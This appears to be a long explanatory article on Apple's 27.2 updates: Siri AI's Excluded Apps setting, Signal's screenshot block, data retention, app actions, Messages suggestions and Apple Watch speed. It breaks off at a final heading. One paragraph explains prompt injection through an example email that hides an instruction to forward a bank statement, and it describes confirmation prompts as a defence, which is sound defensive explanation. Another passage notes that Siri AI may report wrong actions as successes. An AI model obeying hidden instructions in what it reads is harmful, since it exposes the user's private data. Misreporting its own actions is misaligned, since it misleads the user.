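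It is reasonable to infer that Siri requests don't send an excluded app's content to a server, because the phone can't include a message that Siri AI can't read. But the app may still send that content to its own servers, and the phone may back it up to iCloud.

Notification summaries may be another gap. Apple Intelligence can summarize notifications, but Apple's description of Excluded Apps mentions Siri, Search and suggestions, not these summaries. In an earlier article about AI and secure chat, EFF argued that companies should do this kind of processing on the device, and complained that poor documentation made it hard to tell what they actually did. Until Apple clarifies this, a cautious user can separately turn off notification summaries for a sensitive app, or stop the app from showing message text in its notifications.

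### Copies outside the excluded app

Excluded Apps works app by app, but the same information is often in several apps. If someone excludes the Gmail app but has added the same account to Apple's Mail, Siri AI can presumably still find the messages through Mail. If they exclude Messages, any photos they saved from conversations are still in their photo library. Screenshots of Signal chats are saved there too.

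Saved conversations with Siri AI raise the same problem. If a user asks Siri AI to read out a message from their doctor and later excludes Messages, the answer containing the doctor's words stays in the Siri app's history, where conversation recall may be able to find it.

Neither Apple's description of the setting nor coverage of the update mentions saved conversations. The design gives some reason to expect that they remain, because the excluded app is Messages but the copy belongs to the Siri app. To remove the copied text, the system would need to have recorded where each part of an answer came from. Users who exclude an app because it contains something sensitive are therefore safer also deleting the conversations in which Siri AI quoted from it. To check whether exclusion alone is enough, they can ask Siri AI in a new conversation what it said about the doctor's message.

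### Encrypted messages on a readable screen

EFF's main concern is how AI features treat messages with end-to-end encryption. When Ana sends Ben a message in an app such as Signal, her phone scrambles it so that only the devices in the conversation can unscramble it. The company that runs the service relays the message but can't read it. Ben's phone then unscrambles the message and displays it, so any software that can read his screen can read the message without breaking the encryption.

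If the message contains a clinic's address and Ben asks Siri AI how long it takes to get there, Siri AI needs the address. It may handle the request on the phone or send it to Private Cloud Compute, and the screen doesn't show Ben which. Ana has no say in this and probably never finds out. Klosowski's October post makes the same point about AI features in general, that the content of a secure chat may leave the phone without its owner's knowledge even with privacy protections in place.

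Ben may not know how much he shares when he asks Siri AI a question. On a Mac, for example, asking about one message from Ana could also share the rest of the visible chat. Encryption never stopped Ben from copying Ana's message or showing it to a friend, but he would know he had done that.

Apple describes Siri AI as "private by design", and its promise that Private Cloud Compute stores no personal data is meant for cases like Ben's. Private Cloud Compute is a form of confidential computing, in which a server's hardware and software keep its operator from seeing the data it processes. Signal argues that such systems are not a full solution because the operator still decides how strong the guarantee is and whether to keep offering it. If Apple changed its design, Signal could do nothing about it, even though its users chose Signal partly to avoid relying on a company like Apple.

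### Signal's block on screen capture

Signal responded on 20 November, when Meredith Whittaker (2026), president of the nonprofit Signal Foundation, announced in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* that the app would prevent screenshots on iOS 27 to keep Siri AI from capturing chats. Klosowski (2026) wrote in EFF's *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* that the block is on by default, so people only need to update the app.

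Signal had taken a similar step in May 2025, when it blocked screenshots on Windows 11 because of Recall, a Microsoft feature that regularly saves pictures of the screen so users can search them later. Whittaker calls the new problem similar, and writes that the assistants "scan" the screen and that the captured data goes to whatever local database or remote server they use.

Recall, however, takes screenshots automatically while people work, whereas EFF describes onscreen awareness as something the user calls up. People outside Apple can't easily tell how much Siri AI captures or whether it stores any of it. Whittaker similarly complains that Signal's developers spent months investigating how the assistants on iOS and Android access app data because the companies had documented so little of it.

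Whittaker's post and *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026) describe how the block works on each system. The latter also draws on the app's published source code.

| System | What Signal does | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone with iOS 27 | Blocks screenshots by default, including in the App Switcher | Users can turn off the block |
| Android | Blocks screenshots once it detects an assistant trying to read the screen | Signal can't detect the assistant on some phones |
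| Mac | Doesn't block screenshots | Users have to add Signal to Excluded Apps |
| Windows 11 | Has blocked screenshots by default since 2025 | Users can turn off the block |

In *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data*, published on the cybersecurity news site The Record, Smalley (2026) described the change more broadly, reporting that Signal would block screenshots by default for people who use Google's or Apple's operating systems. This is right for iPhones, but on Android the block takes effect only when an assistant is involved, and Macs don't have it.

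The block prevents iPhone users from saving a picture of a chat, whether to keep directions for a trip or to document harassment, unless they first turn off Block Siri AI in Signal's privacy menu. When Signal introduced its Windows block in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (2025), it acknowledged that screen readers and magnifiers for people with visual impairments might not work properly with it. Accessibility features on the iPhone don't necessarily have the same problem.

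Signal chose this blunt method because Apple offers developers no simple way to stop the assistant without also blocking users' own screenshots. The method doesn't work on the Mac, where Signal found no dependable way for an app to prevent single screenshots because macOS protects only against continuous screen recording. Signal therefore advises Mac users to add Signal to Excluded Apps.

iPhone users can use both protections, which work separately. Someone who needs screenshots could also turn off Block Siri AI and exclude Signal in Apple's settings instead. If EFF is right about onscreen awareness, this would keep Siri AI away from the chats and still allow screenshots. The user would then be relying on Apple's setting rather than on Signal's.

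Whittaker calls the remedy "incomplete" and says an assistant might get messages without a screenshot, for example by reading the files that an app keeps on the device. Whittaker does not say that Siri AI is known to do this.

Other people's devices are the larger gap. According to Signal's *Screen Security* help page, screen protection covers only the user's own device. Everyone in a group chat receives the same messages, so one member who uses a Mac or has the block turned off is enough to expose the conversation to an assistant. If each member of a group of 20 independently has a 90 percent chance of being protected, the chance that all of them are protected is about 12 percent (0.9 to the power of 20). At 99 percent, it would be about 82 percent.

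### Who should decide

Excluded Apps leaves the decision to the user, as EFF asked. Neither Apple nor an app's developer can tell what a particular user needs. One Signal user may be a journalist with sources to protect, while another may have poor eyesight and want Siri AI to describe whatever is on the screen.

This approach protects only people who know about the setting and use it. Apple leaves apps accessible until the user excludes them, and most people keep the default settings. The user's choice also affects other people, as in the group chat, where Ben's settings determine what happens to Ana's messages.

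Signal wants developers to have the choice as well. Whittaker asks Apple, Google and Microsoft for an "easy and well-documented way" for developers to opt their apps out of AI access, covering notifications and stored files as well as the screen. Signal could then protect all its users at once, as it already does with encryption, without blocking their screenshots. Developers already decide what to supply to Spotlight, and Signal is in effect asking Apple to extend that control to the screen.

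Developers might also use an opt-out for reasons unrelated to privacy. A company with a rival assistant could block Siri AI and tell users it was protecting their messages. Users who wanted Siri AI's help with that app couldn't override the block. Signal currently avoids this problem by blocking capture by default but letting users turn the block off. If Apple built a developer opt-out the same way, it would meet most of EFF's and Signal's demands, and the remaining disagreement would be about who sets the default.

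For now, Apple determines which controls exist and how much it documents. It has said little in public about Signal's request. Apple did not immediately respond to The Record's questions, and Google and Microsoft declined to comment, according to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits*. Whittaker writes that Signal is "cautiously optimistic" because Apple and Google are talking to it about how their assistants should treat sensitive apps. Neither company had announced a developer opt-out by the end of November.

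Excluded Apps applies to Apple's own Siri, Search and suggestions, so it shouldn't be taken as protection against other companies' AI agents. Whittaker cites Meta's Muse as an agent that can reach app data through the broad permissions people grant during setup. Some agents do this through accessibility settings, which exist to help people with disabilities use their devices.

### Gemini's controls on Android

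EFF also looked at how Android users can limit Gemini, Google's assistant. The controls are in several places and are stricter than Apple's in one respect but weaker in others.

Gemini's access to apps is opt-in. Users can manage this access or disconnect an app in the Gemini app under Settings > Personal Intelligence > Connected Apps. EFF likes the opt-in approach but finds the process less intuitive than Apple's new list. Signal doesn't support these connections, so Gemini can't read its chats through them.

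Gemini can still access Signal's content by reading the user's notifications if the user has turned on an option named Device Assistance. Gemini also needs this option for basic tasks such as setting a timer by voice, so EFF assumes that most people have it on.

Google's equivalent of onscreen awareness is screen context, which lets Gemini read what is on the display. Users can turn it off, but only for all apps at once. EFF wants Google to let people turn off notification reading and screen context for individual apps.

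By late November, Google had split screen context into two options, one for text and one for screenshots. With both turned off, users can still ask Gemini about the screen with the "Ask about…" command. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent automatic reading, but the options don't put a chat entirely off limits. EFF reports that Siri AI on an iPhone won't answer even a user's direct questions about an excluded app.

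Siri's onscreen awareness can be used with a new iPhone app until the user excludes it, whereas Gemini needs the user's permission to connect directly to a new Android app. Apple's Excluded Apps list is the better tool for someone mainly worried about a single app, such as Signal, because it keeps Siri from using that app's screen without affecting the rest of the phone.

### What Apple keeps of Siri requests

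Excluded Apps limits what Siri AI can read, but not what Apple keeps from users' requests. Apple describes its retention practices in several documents, but the available statements on transcripts date from July, before Siri AI's public release, and Apple may have revised them since.

Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* states that the company may use transcripts of what people say to Siri to improve Siri, Search, Translate and its speech recognition. Apple may also have staff review a small share of the transcripts, and may keep the reviewed ones for more than two years. A history of requests stays on the device, where Siri can use it to personalize its responses.

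The device may also send information to Apple that helps Siri interpret a request, such as contacts' names, nicknames and relationships to the user. Siri needs this to act on a request like "call my dad". Some of it can come from other companies' apps, if the user has let them work with Siri.

Apple treats recordings of the user's voice differently from transcripts. It stores and reviews a sample of recordings only from people who agree, according to Apple's *Turn Improve Siri & Dictation on or off*. Apple asks for this permission during iPhone or Mac setup, so people who have forgotten their answer may want to check it.

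According to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, reviewers examine both the request and Siri's response, and may also see related details such as contact names or the apps on the device. Only Apple employees can listen to the recordings. Apple says it never sells the request history or uses it to build a marketing profile.

The response deserves more attention now than it did with the older Siri, which often just gave a weather forecast or confirmed that it had set an alarm. Siri AI's answer to "What did Dana say about the tiles?" contains Dana's words. If Apple reviews Siri AI the same way, an employee could read part of a message from someone who never agreed to a review.

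The transcript policy is hard to reconcile with Apple's other statements. *How private can Apple's new Siri really be?* (Hindi, 2026) summarized Apple's position in June as a promise not to retain users' data after processing it. That promise may apply only to the personal data that Private Cloud Compute handles, while the transcript policy covers what people say to Siri. This distinction works for "set a timer" but not for a dictated private message, which is itself personal data. Excluding Messages would prevent Siri AI from quoting Dana, but it can't remove sensitive details from what users say to Siri.

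### The case for an on-device option

EFF would like Apple to go further and let people limit AI features to those that run on the device. It points to Samsung, which has offered this option for Galaxy AI, the AI features on its phones.

In June, Apple didn't offer organizations an option to allow Apple Intelligence but keep all of its processing on the device. When someone asked about this in *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple product manager replied that Apple doesn't provide such an option, although organizations can turn off individual features. A hospital that wants to keep patients' data away from outside servers therefore has to work out which features might use those servers and disable each one.

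With Excluded Apps, an individual user like Ben has to choose between getting Siri AI's help with his Signal chat and keeping the chat private. An on-device option would let him ask about the clinic's address in the chat without any risk of the phone sending the chat to a server.

With an on-device option, Ben would get weaker answers, or none when a request needed one of Apple's larger models. Apple could reduce this problem by asking before it sends a request to a server, so that Ben could allow it for a recipe and refuse it for a medical message. An on-device option would do little to address Signal's complaint about local databases. If Siri AI kept a copy of a chat on the phone, Signal still couldn't delete it when the original message disappeared.

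## Actions across apps, and changes in Messages, Photos, FaceTime and Apple Music

Besides reading information in apps, Siri AI can send a message, move a meeting or add pictures to an album. A mistake in any of these actions may affect other people. The 27.2 updates added little to these actions. The main addition is a set of one-tap suggestions in Messages, which offer some of them before the user asks.

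### How Siri AI acts inside an app

For app actions, the app's developer declares in advance what the app can do, using App Intents, a programming framework Apple introduced in 2022. Some AI agents instead use an app the way a person does, by looking at the screen and tapping buttons.

An intent is one thing an app can do, such as create a calendar event. The developer writes the code for it and names the details it needs, which for an event might be a title, a time and guests. Developers also describe the things their app contains, such as events, notes or photos, which Apple calls entities.

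App Schemas are Apple's templates for common intents and entities. A developer who matches a mail app's send action to the template tells the system that the code sends mail and which input is the recipient. According to Apple's *What’s new in iOS 27*, an overview for developers, people can then ask for the action in their own words. The developer doesn't have to define phrases, or change the code when Siri adds support for a new language. With App Shortcuts, an older part of the same framework, developers had to supply the phrases.

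MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* includes the sample request "Move my 2pm meeting to Thursday." The system first has to narrow down the possible actions. MacRumors says the App Toolbox identifies which app tools might be useful for a request. For this one, the obvious candidate is Calendar's action for changing an event.

The model then looks for the event to move, which is at 2pm, presumably today, and turns "Thursday" into a date. The user gave no new time, so the sensible choice is to keep 2pm. The system passes the event, date and time to Calendar, and Calendar's own code moves the meeting.

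Apple hasn't published what its model produces at each step, but language models usually use tools by writing the name of an action and a set of values, which ordinary software then carries out. The model can therefore pick the wrong meeting, but it can't make Calendar do something that Calendar has no code for. Siri AI also can't run an action that the developer never declared, even when the user can see a button for it, which explains some refusals.

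Requests about what's on screen also require developers to link parts of the display to entities, using Apple's View Annotations API. Someone looking at a recipe can then say "save this to my favorites", and the app can identify which stored recipe they mean. Without the link, Siri AI might read the recipe's text correctly but fail to identify which item to save.

### One request, two apps

Another of MacRumors' examples is "Send all the photos from today to Eric", which requires Siri to find the pictures in Photos and send them through Messages.

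The date alone may not identify the photos the user wants, because a day's photos may also include screenshots, a picture of a parking space and six attempts at the same group portrait. Although "all" suggests every photo from that day, someone just back from a picnic with Eric probably means the picnic photos. Siri AI can take the request literally, guess at a smaller set, or ask the user.

Next, Siri AI has to identify Eric. If there are two Erics in Contacts, it could choose the one the user writes to more often. That will usually be right, but a mistake could embarrass the user. It also has to choose an app, because the user didn't mention Messages and may normally talk to Eric in WhatsApp. Siri AI can use WhatsApp only if its developer has declared a suitable action that accepts photos.

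Sending the message is the only step that is hard to undo. Searching the photo library changes nothing, so an error there wastes only a few seconds if the user catches it before the message is sent. Apple lets people unsend an iMessage for two minutes, but Eric may already have seen it. The best time to show the user the chosen photos and the recipient is therefore just before sending, when Siri AI has settled all the details.

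### Checks before sending, deleting or buying

App Intents lets developers add this kind of check. An action's code can show the user what it is about to do and wait for approval. It can also require the user to unlock the device first.

In other companies' apps, the check therefore depends partly on the developer. Apple's overview for developers contains no general rule about which actions Siri AI must confirm, so some apps may not ask before doing something permanent. The protection users can expect depends on the type of action.

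Older versions of Siri showed or read out a message and asked before sending it, unless the user had turned on automatic sending. It is unclear whether Siri AI does the same for every kind of request, including requests to send a batch of photos. People can test this safely by asking it to send something to themselves.

Several of Apple's apps, including Photos, keep deleted items for a while, so a deletion can often be undone. Apps from other companies may delete items immediately and permanently.

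Users have to approve Apple Pay purchases with a face scan, a fingerprint or a passcode, and this check doesn't depend on Siri. MacRumors reported in November that Apple was keeping the fingerprint requirement for Apple Pay on the iPhone Duo even as it tested face unlocking for the phone's Lock Screen. A food delivery app that already has the customer's card on file can charge it without Apple Pay, and then the only check may be the one the app's developer wrote.

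Confirmation also helps against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for an AI in text it will read. For example, an email might contain a line telling any AI assistant to forward the user's latest bank statement to a certain address. If the user asked Siri AI to deal with that email and the model treated the line as part of the request, the user could still refuse when asked to confirm sending the statement to a stranger.

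Asking for approval works only if people read the prompt. If Siri AI asks about every small action, people will learn to tap yes without looking. It makes more sense for it to set a timer without asking, and to ask only about actions that reach other people, destroy something or cost money.

### Which third-party apps take part

Siri AI can act in third-party apps that support app actions, according to MacRumors. To add this support, developers write intents and entities, match them to Apple's schemas where a suitable one exists, and annotate the screens people are likely to ask about. Apple also provides a testing framework that runs these actions through the same parts of the system that Siri uses, so developers can find faults before release.

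Supplying content to Spotlight is a separate job from declaring actions, though Apple now uses entity schemas for part of it. A notes app could let Siri AI find old notes but not create new ones, or the reverse. The electric car apps gave Siri AI a battery reading in July, but the published accounts don't show that it could also lock the car or start charging it.

It is hard to name third-party apps that had added actions for Siri AI by late 2026. Apple's examples of apps in which Siri AI can act are its own Messages, Music and Reminders, and MacRumors mentions third-party support without naming any apps. Some third-party apps may still have had them, because many used the App Intents framework before Siri AI existed to offer their actions in Shortcuts, Apple's tool for automating tasks.

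Users can also check Shortcuts for a rough idea of whether Siri AI can act in an app. If the app has no actions there, Siri AI probably has none to run. Even if it has some, the developer may not have adopted the schemas, so the only sure test is to try a harmless request.

Developers whose apps earn money from advertising have a reason to hesitate, because they lose a visit each time Siri AI does the job without opening the app. Paid apps, such as task managers, have more to gain, since voice control makes them more useful and the customer has already paid.

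### What reviewers have found

There is little hands-on evidence about app actions, and most of it is from before 27.2. Engadget's reviewer tried the iOS 27 beta and liked using Siri to control timers, stopwatches and alarms, calling it "direct and swift". The older Siri could already set a timer, and these actions are about the easiest there are because they take place in one of Apple's own apps, need only a time or a duration, and are simple to undo.

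The same reviewer's trouble with delivery messages in Gmail could also make an action fail, because Siri AI has to find the delivery date before it can add a delivery to the calendar. To the user, it would look as though Siri AI couldn't add an event, when it actually hadn't found the email.

Mistakes that Siri AI reports as successes are harder to catch than refusals. When Siri AI refuses a request, the user knows to do the job by hand, but if it moves the wrong meeting and reports that the meeting has moved, the user may find out only when nobody turns up. Until someone publishes a test that compares Siri AI's reports with what happened in the apps, it is worth opening the app to check anything important.

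### What 27.2 added to app actions

The Mac changes are the most clearly documented. ソフトアンテナ's *macOS Golden Gate 27.2公開。Siri AIの強化と言語対応拡大が中心の大型アップデート* (2026), a post on a Japanese software blog, includes Apple's notes in English. The notes list five items under Siri AI, including conversation recall, the wider range of personal data, Excluded Apps and the new languages. The list settles the earlier question of whether Macs got the first two features.

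The only change that involves doing something in an app is in Mail, where a new formatting bar includes Write with Siri, the systemwide writing tool. The tool arrived with the version 27 systems, so this is a shortcut to an existing feature.

For the iPhone, 凤凰网's *苹果iOS/iPadOS 27.2正式版发布* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, gives a list compiled from foreign coverage that also has five items under Siri AI. Four match the Mac's, and the fifth lets users select and copy part of an answer instead of all of it. This is useful for putting an address into a message, though users have to paste it themselves.

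The table separates what Siri AI could already do on request from what 27.2 added. The middle column's examples come from MacRumors' summer coverage, except for Reminders, which is on Apple's list of supported apps.

| App | Already in version 27 | New in 27.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Write a quick reply to an email | On the Mac, Write with Siri in the formatting bar |
| Calendar | Add a meeting, move a meeting | Suggestions in Messages to add an event |
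| Reminders | Actions on request | Suggestions in Messages to add a reminder |
| Photos | Send the day's photos to someone, add photos to an album | No new action reported |
| Maps | Get directions with a stop on the way | Suggestions in Messages to show a place |

Existing actions may still have become more useful, because Siri AI has more data to fill in the details. For example, it can now use the guest list to work out which event "Move my meeting with Priya to Thursday" refers to. Conversation recall could similarly help when someone asks Siri AI to put last week's restaurant in the calendar. Nobody has published a test of such combinations.

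### Changes in the four apps

Apple released the new versions of these apps together with the Siri AI changes, but not every change in them involves the assistant. The table attributes a change to Siri AI if people use it by asking the assistant, to Apple Intelligence if it involves Apple's AI features but not the assistant, and to the app alone if it involves neither.

| App | Change in 27.2 | Belongs to |
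|---|---|---|
| Messages | One-tap suggestions based on the conversation | Apple Intelligence |
| Photos | Better controls and reminders in Shared Albums | The app alone |
| Photos | Support for SynthID watermarks | Apple Intelligence |
| FaceTime | Interpreters and captioners on calls, two cameras in group calls | The app alone |
| Apple Music | New icon and colors | The app alone |

None of them belongs to Siri AI by this definition. The suggestions in Messages come closest. Lovejoy (2026), in *If Apple's AI suggestions in Messages annoys you, there's a solution*, called them a Siri AI feature, while MacRumors called them an Apple Intelligence feature in June. MacRumors' label fits better, because Apple's Mac notes list them under "Other", apart from the Siri AI items, and users don't have to ask Siri for them.

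### Suggested Actions in Messages

When a message contains something the user may want to act on, a button appears that lets them do so. Apple calls this feature Suggestions in its release notes and Suggested Actions in the Settings app.

Apple announced the feature in June and included it in the summer betas, but removed it before iOS 27 came out (Christoffel, 2026, *iOS 27.2 adds new Messages feature that’s already a favorite*). It came back in the 27.2 betas.

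iPhones could already do a simpler version of this. For years they have underlined dates, addresses and flight numbers in messages, so that a tap on "Friday at 7" can create an event. That method looks for text with a recognizable form. "Could you grab some milk on your way home?" has no date or address in it, and nothing about its form marks it as a task. Software has to understand the sentence to see that a reminder would help.

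*Apple adds 3 new ways to customize your iPhone in iOS 27.2* (Maxam, 2026), which draws on 9to5Mac's reporting, lists five kinds of suggestion. The calendar example below is Apple's and the reminder example is Maxam's. The other examples are invented to fit each kind's name.

| Suggestion | A message that might prompt it |
|---|---|
| Add to Calendar | Plans for a dinner |
| Add to Reminders | A friend's request to pick something up |
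| Add to Notes | A list of books to read |
| Show in Maps | The name of a café where people are meeting |
| Flights and Packages | A flight number or a delivery update |

These five do not include photos, although a request for photos was one of Apple's own examples in June. MacRumors said then that Messages would recognize such a request and offer to search the photo library, using people, places and keywords from the conversation. Apple may have left this out of 27.2, or it may treat it as a separate feature without its own switch. The second possibility has some support from All Things How, a technology guide site, which described some suggestions beneath the message in the beta and others in the top row of the keyboard, where a button for adding photos to a reply would make sense.

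The feature doesn't work on every iPhone that can install iOS 27.2. All Things How noted that it needs a device that supports Apple Intelligence and would work only in English at first.

Plans that develop over several messages are harder. Suppose Maya proposes dinner at Marco's on Friday, the user replies that Saturday at seven would be better, and Maya agrees. The place is in Maya's first message but the final day and time are in the reply, so a suggestion based only on her first message would put dinner on the wrong day. Apple says the feature uses the context of the conversation, which implies that it looks at more than one message, but doesn't say how far back it looks.

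A wrong suggestion does little harm if the user ignores it. Tapping it confirms the action, and most of these actions affect only the user's own calendar or lists. The greater risk is that people trust the button and don't check the date. A delivery suggestion could also make a scam more convincing if Messages offered to track a package that a fraudster had invented.

Opinions so far are favorable. Christoffel counts the feature among his favorites from the summer and writes that it "didn’t feel like AI at all". Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Releases iOS and iPadOS 27.2 with Apple Pencil Support*, doesn't use it much but finds it handy for capturing information when short of time. Neither reports how often it misses a plan or offers something useless.

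Lovejoy expected it to annoy some people, and reported on 6 October, while 27.2 was still in testing, that a fix was coming. In the finished version, users can turn off each kind of suggestion separately in Settings > Apps > Messages > Suggested Actions. For example, they can turn off the Notes suggestion and keep the one for Calendar.

To offer suggestions, the system has to analyze messages as they arrive, without a request from the user. Turning off all five kinds should remove the buttons, but it is less clear whether this would stop the analysis. Apple also doesn't say in its release notes whether the analysis happens on the device.

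The Excluded Apps setting may or may not affect the buttons in Messages. Apple says the setting covers "Siri, Search, and suggestions", and "suggestions" could include those buttons or only the suggestions that the system makes elsewhere. Anyone who has excluded Messages can check by asking a friend to text them a dinner invitation.

### Photos

Shared Albums let several people collect pictures in one place. Since 27.2, participants can edit captions and comments after posting them, and the app helps them avoid adding duplicates. It can also show a reminder before an album expires. The reminder is the most important of the three changes, because a wedding guest, for example, may not have saved the other guests' pictures and would lose them when the album expired.

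The other addition is support for SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-generated content. In an image, SynthID is a pattern of pixel changes too small for people to see. Detection software can find it, often even after someone has cropped or compressed the picture. Apple says the support covers Photos and Image Playground, its app for making images with AI, and will help people tell whether AI tools made or altered a picture.

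Apple's wording could mean that its apps read the watermark, that they add it to images people make with Apple's tools, or both. 凤凰网 says the apps recognize the watermark and can show users whether AI created or changed a picture.

A watermark is much better evidence when it is present than when it is absent. Many image generators don't use SynthID, so the check won't flag their pictures. Suppose 30 of the 100 pictures in a group chat are AI-made and half of those carry the watermark. The check would find 15 of them, and a user who took "no watermark found" to mean "real photo" would be wrong about 15 of the other 85 pictures, or about 18 percent.

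### FaceTime

People can now add a human sign-language interpreter or live captioner from an outside service to a FaceTime call. This is not an AI feature. Apple's devices can also generate captions automatically, but these don't help someone who wants to sign, and a human captioner may cope better with poor sound or several people talking at once. Adding an interpreter or captioner makes the call less private because another person hears it, which may matter much more when someone is talking to a lawyer than to relatives.

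The second change extends Dual Capture, which sends video from an iPhone's front and rear cameras at the same time, to group calls. A user can now show several relatives a new apartment and still appear on screen. Voorhees notes that the feature requires a recent iPhone.

Apple also brought FaceTime links to the Apple TV with tvOS 27.2, according to a headline on the site Levytam writes for. None of these changes gives Siri AI a new action in FaceTime.

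### Apple Music

The changes to Apple Music are cosmetic. Its icon is now black and white instead of red, the selected tab has changed from red to blue, and the widgets have a black background.

The new Music icon was still one of the most noticeable parts of the release. *Everything new in iOS 27.2* (Pandey, 2026) mentions it in its headline, and people who find apps by color may need a few days to get used to the change from red. Siri AI could already act in Music before the update, and the new icon doesn't change what it can do there.

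## Faster responses on Apple Watch

Faster responses are the only Siri AI change in the 27.2 updates that outlets reported for the Apple Watch alone. The watch probably needed them most, because it relies on a paired iPhone for much of the work. In the summer betas, Siri AI was so slow on the watch that people had trouble setting a timer.

### Which watches can run it

The Apple Watch Series 9 supports Siri AI, according to Apple's watch user guide. Apple's June announcements were inconsistent about this, probably by mistake, since MacRumors reported at the time that Apple had accidentally left the model off its watchOS 27 compatibility page.

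Because the paired iPhone must support Siri AI too, someone with a Series 10 and an iPhone 12 won't get it on either device.

Apple dropped five older watches from watchOS 27, including the first Ultra. TechRadar's *It's the most convenient way to interact with Siri* quotes Cait Dooley, who markets the watch for Apple, as saying the new features "work best with the processing power" of the newer models. Several MacRumors readers found it odd that Siri AI needs a newer watch when the iPhone does the processing. Dooley didn't say which task requires a newer watch, but it may plausibly be speech recognition. The Series 9, from 2023, was the first Apple Watch that could handle simple Siri requests by itself.

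### How the watch and the iPhone share the work

MacStories' *watchOS 27*, a hands-on preview from July, describes Siri AI as sending requests to the paired iPhone. In one of the reviewer's tests, Siri AI found the seat numbers for a show.

The watch has to record a question like that itself. It starts listening when the user says "Hey Siri", raises the watch to speak or holds down the Digital Crown. Apple hasn't explained whether the watch or the phone then turns the speech into text.

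The iPhone then takes over. It has the index of the user's mail and messages, so it is the obvious place to look for the tickets. Presumably it also routes the question as it does its own requests, either to a model on the phone or to Private Cloud Compute.

Siri's more expressive voices on the watch also use models on the paired iPhone, according to Apple's September notes, which iClarified's *watchOS 27 Release Notes* (2026) reprinted. If the phone can't run those models, the watch doesn't get the voices.

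An Apple engineer's reply in *Fondation Models + Core AI on watchOS*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, suggests a reason for this arrangement. Small AI models can run on the watch without a phone or an internet connection, but the engineer advises against larger ones because the battery is limited. The advice was for app developers, but the same battery limit applies to Siri AI.

### When the iPhone is out of reach

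Apple says the iPhone must be nearby but doesn't define "nearby". A reader who commented on MacRumors' *Siri AI Comes to Apple Watch in watchOS 27 Beta 3* (2026) used the watch with the phone several rooms away. Siri AI suggested an ice cream recipe, added the ingredients to a grocery list and saved the recipe in Notes. A watch can reach its iPhone over Wi-Fi when Bluetooth is out of range, so at home "nearby" may mean anywhere with a Wi-Fi signal.

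It is less clear what happens when someone uses a cellular watch after leaving their phone at home. A developer asked Apple about this in the forum thread *Are supported Apple Watch models able to access SiriAI*, which has no replies.

Apple's September notes suggest that Siri AI won't work in that case. They state that Workout Buddy, an AI feature that encourages people during exercise, no longer needs an iPhone nearby if the watch has Wi-Fi or a cellular connection, but they don't state this for Siri AI.

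The watch may be able to reach Apple's servers without the iPhone, so that connection may not be the obstacle. In *Can any Apple Watch running WatchOS 27 access PCC via Foundation Models?*, a developer cites Apple's documentation as allowing apps on any watchOS 27 watch to use Private Cloud Compute, and understands that the iPhone isn't involved. If so, the watch could get an answer about the next eclipse without the phone, but not the seat numbers, because the tickets are in the phone's index. Apple would still have to design Siri AI to work this way.

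### Where the time goes

The wait for an answer has five parts, and a software update could shorten each of them to some extent.

| Part | What takes time | What an update could change |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing the request | Recognizing the words and deciding that the user has finished | Faster recognition, a shorter pause before Siri AI responds |
| Sending it | Connecting to the iPhone, and from there to a server if necessary | Fewer dropped connections, less data to send |
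| Finding personal data | Searching the index, sometimes more than once | A faster search, fewer searches |
| Producing the answer | Reading the material and writing a reply | A smaller model, a shorter reply |
| Speaking it | Turning text into sound and playing it | Starting before the whole answer is ready |

Some of these time savings have drawbacks. Siri AI has to wait for a short silence before it can treat a question as finished. If Apple shortened that wait, every answer would come sooner, but Siri AI would interrupt more people who pause to think. In July, it was already sometimes cutting off the MacStories reviewer's questions.

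The time a language model needs depends heavily on the length of its answer, because it writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. A rough formula is:

time = *r* + *n* × *t*

Here *r* is the time the model takes to read the request and any accompanying material, *n* is the number of tokens in the answer, and *t* is the time per token. In an invented example where reading takes 1 second and each token takes 0.05 seconds, a 60-token answer takes 4 seconds and a 20-token answer takes 2. Shorter answers could therefore make the watch feel much faster even with the same model. If the watch began speaking after the first few words, the user would wait little more than a second for either answer.

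Other changes in 27.2 could reduce the speed-up. Siri AI can now search past conversations and more kinds of personal data, so the phone has more to look through and the model may have more to process.

An update can't do much about a weak signal or a slow processor. It also helps little if it speeds up only a small part of the wait. If sending the request takes 1 second of a 6-second wait, making that step twice as fast saves half a second, which few people would notice.

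### The summer betas

Siri AI was in the first developer betas for the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro in June, but not in the first watch beta. Apple mentioned the omission only in a footnote, where it promised Siri AI for a later beta, according to iDrop News' *The Fashionably Late watchOS 27 Beta 2 Has Arrived*. Siri AI was also missing from the second watch beta, released on 23 June, but arrived in the third, on 6 July.

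Zac Hall of 9to5Mac had been looking forward to Siri AI on the Apple Watch. In *Siri AI will make the Apple Watch a fully-fledged AI wearable*, he called it the watch's biggest change in a long time, because a watch is usually unlocked and on the wrist when a phone is locked or out of reach.

By the end of the summer, Hall (2026) was much less happy. In *We need to talk about Siri AI for Apple Watch* (3 September), he called Siri "remarkably unusable" in the July and August betas. He found it slow and unresponsive, and at times it couldn't set alarms or create reminders. He advised anyone timing their cooking to take at least 30 seconds off the timer to allow for the delay. Siri was also very slow at controlling lights and other HomeKit accessories, and at ordinary tasks such as starting a workout or sending a text. He thought Apple might have to delay Siri AI on the watch, or even go back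 to the older Siri.

The MacStories reviewer had similar trouble in July. Requests often failed or timed out, and setting a timer had become impossible. But apps on the same watch opened much faster than before, and Siri AI on the iPhone didn't have these bugs. The fault was therefore more likely in Siri's software on the watch or its connection to the phone than in the watch's overall speed or the models on the phone. A 30-second delay also seems too long for processing a timer request, and would make more sense if the watch was waiting for a connection or retrying after a failure.

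Hall also wrote that the eighth beta, released a few days before his article, had fixed all his problems with Siri AI, a "night-and-day difference". He added that others might still have them, and a reader with an Apple Watch Ultra 2 replied on 9to5Mac that responses were still slow after the latest beta.

Because 27.2 replaced the public release from September, its response times are best compared with that version rather than the July betas. Someone who remembers waiting 30 seconds for a timer might credit 27.2 with an improvement that Apple had already made in the eighth beta.

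### What Apple promises in 27.2

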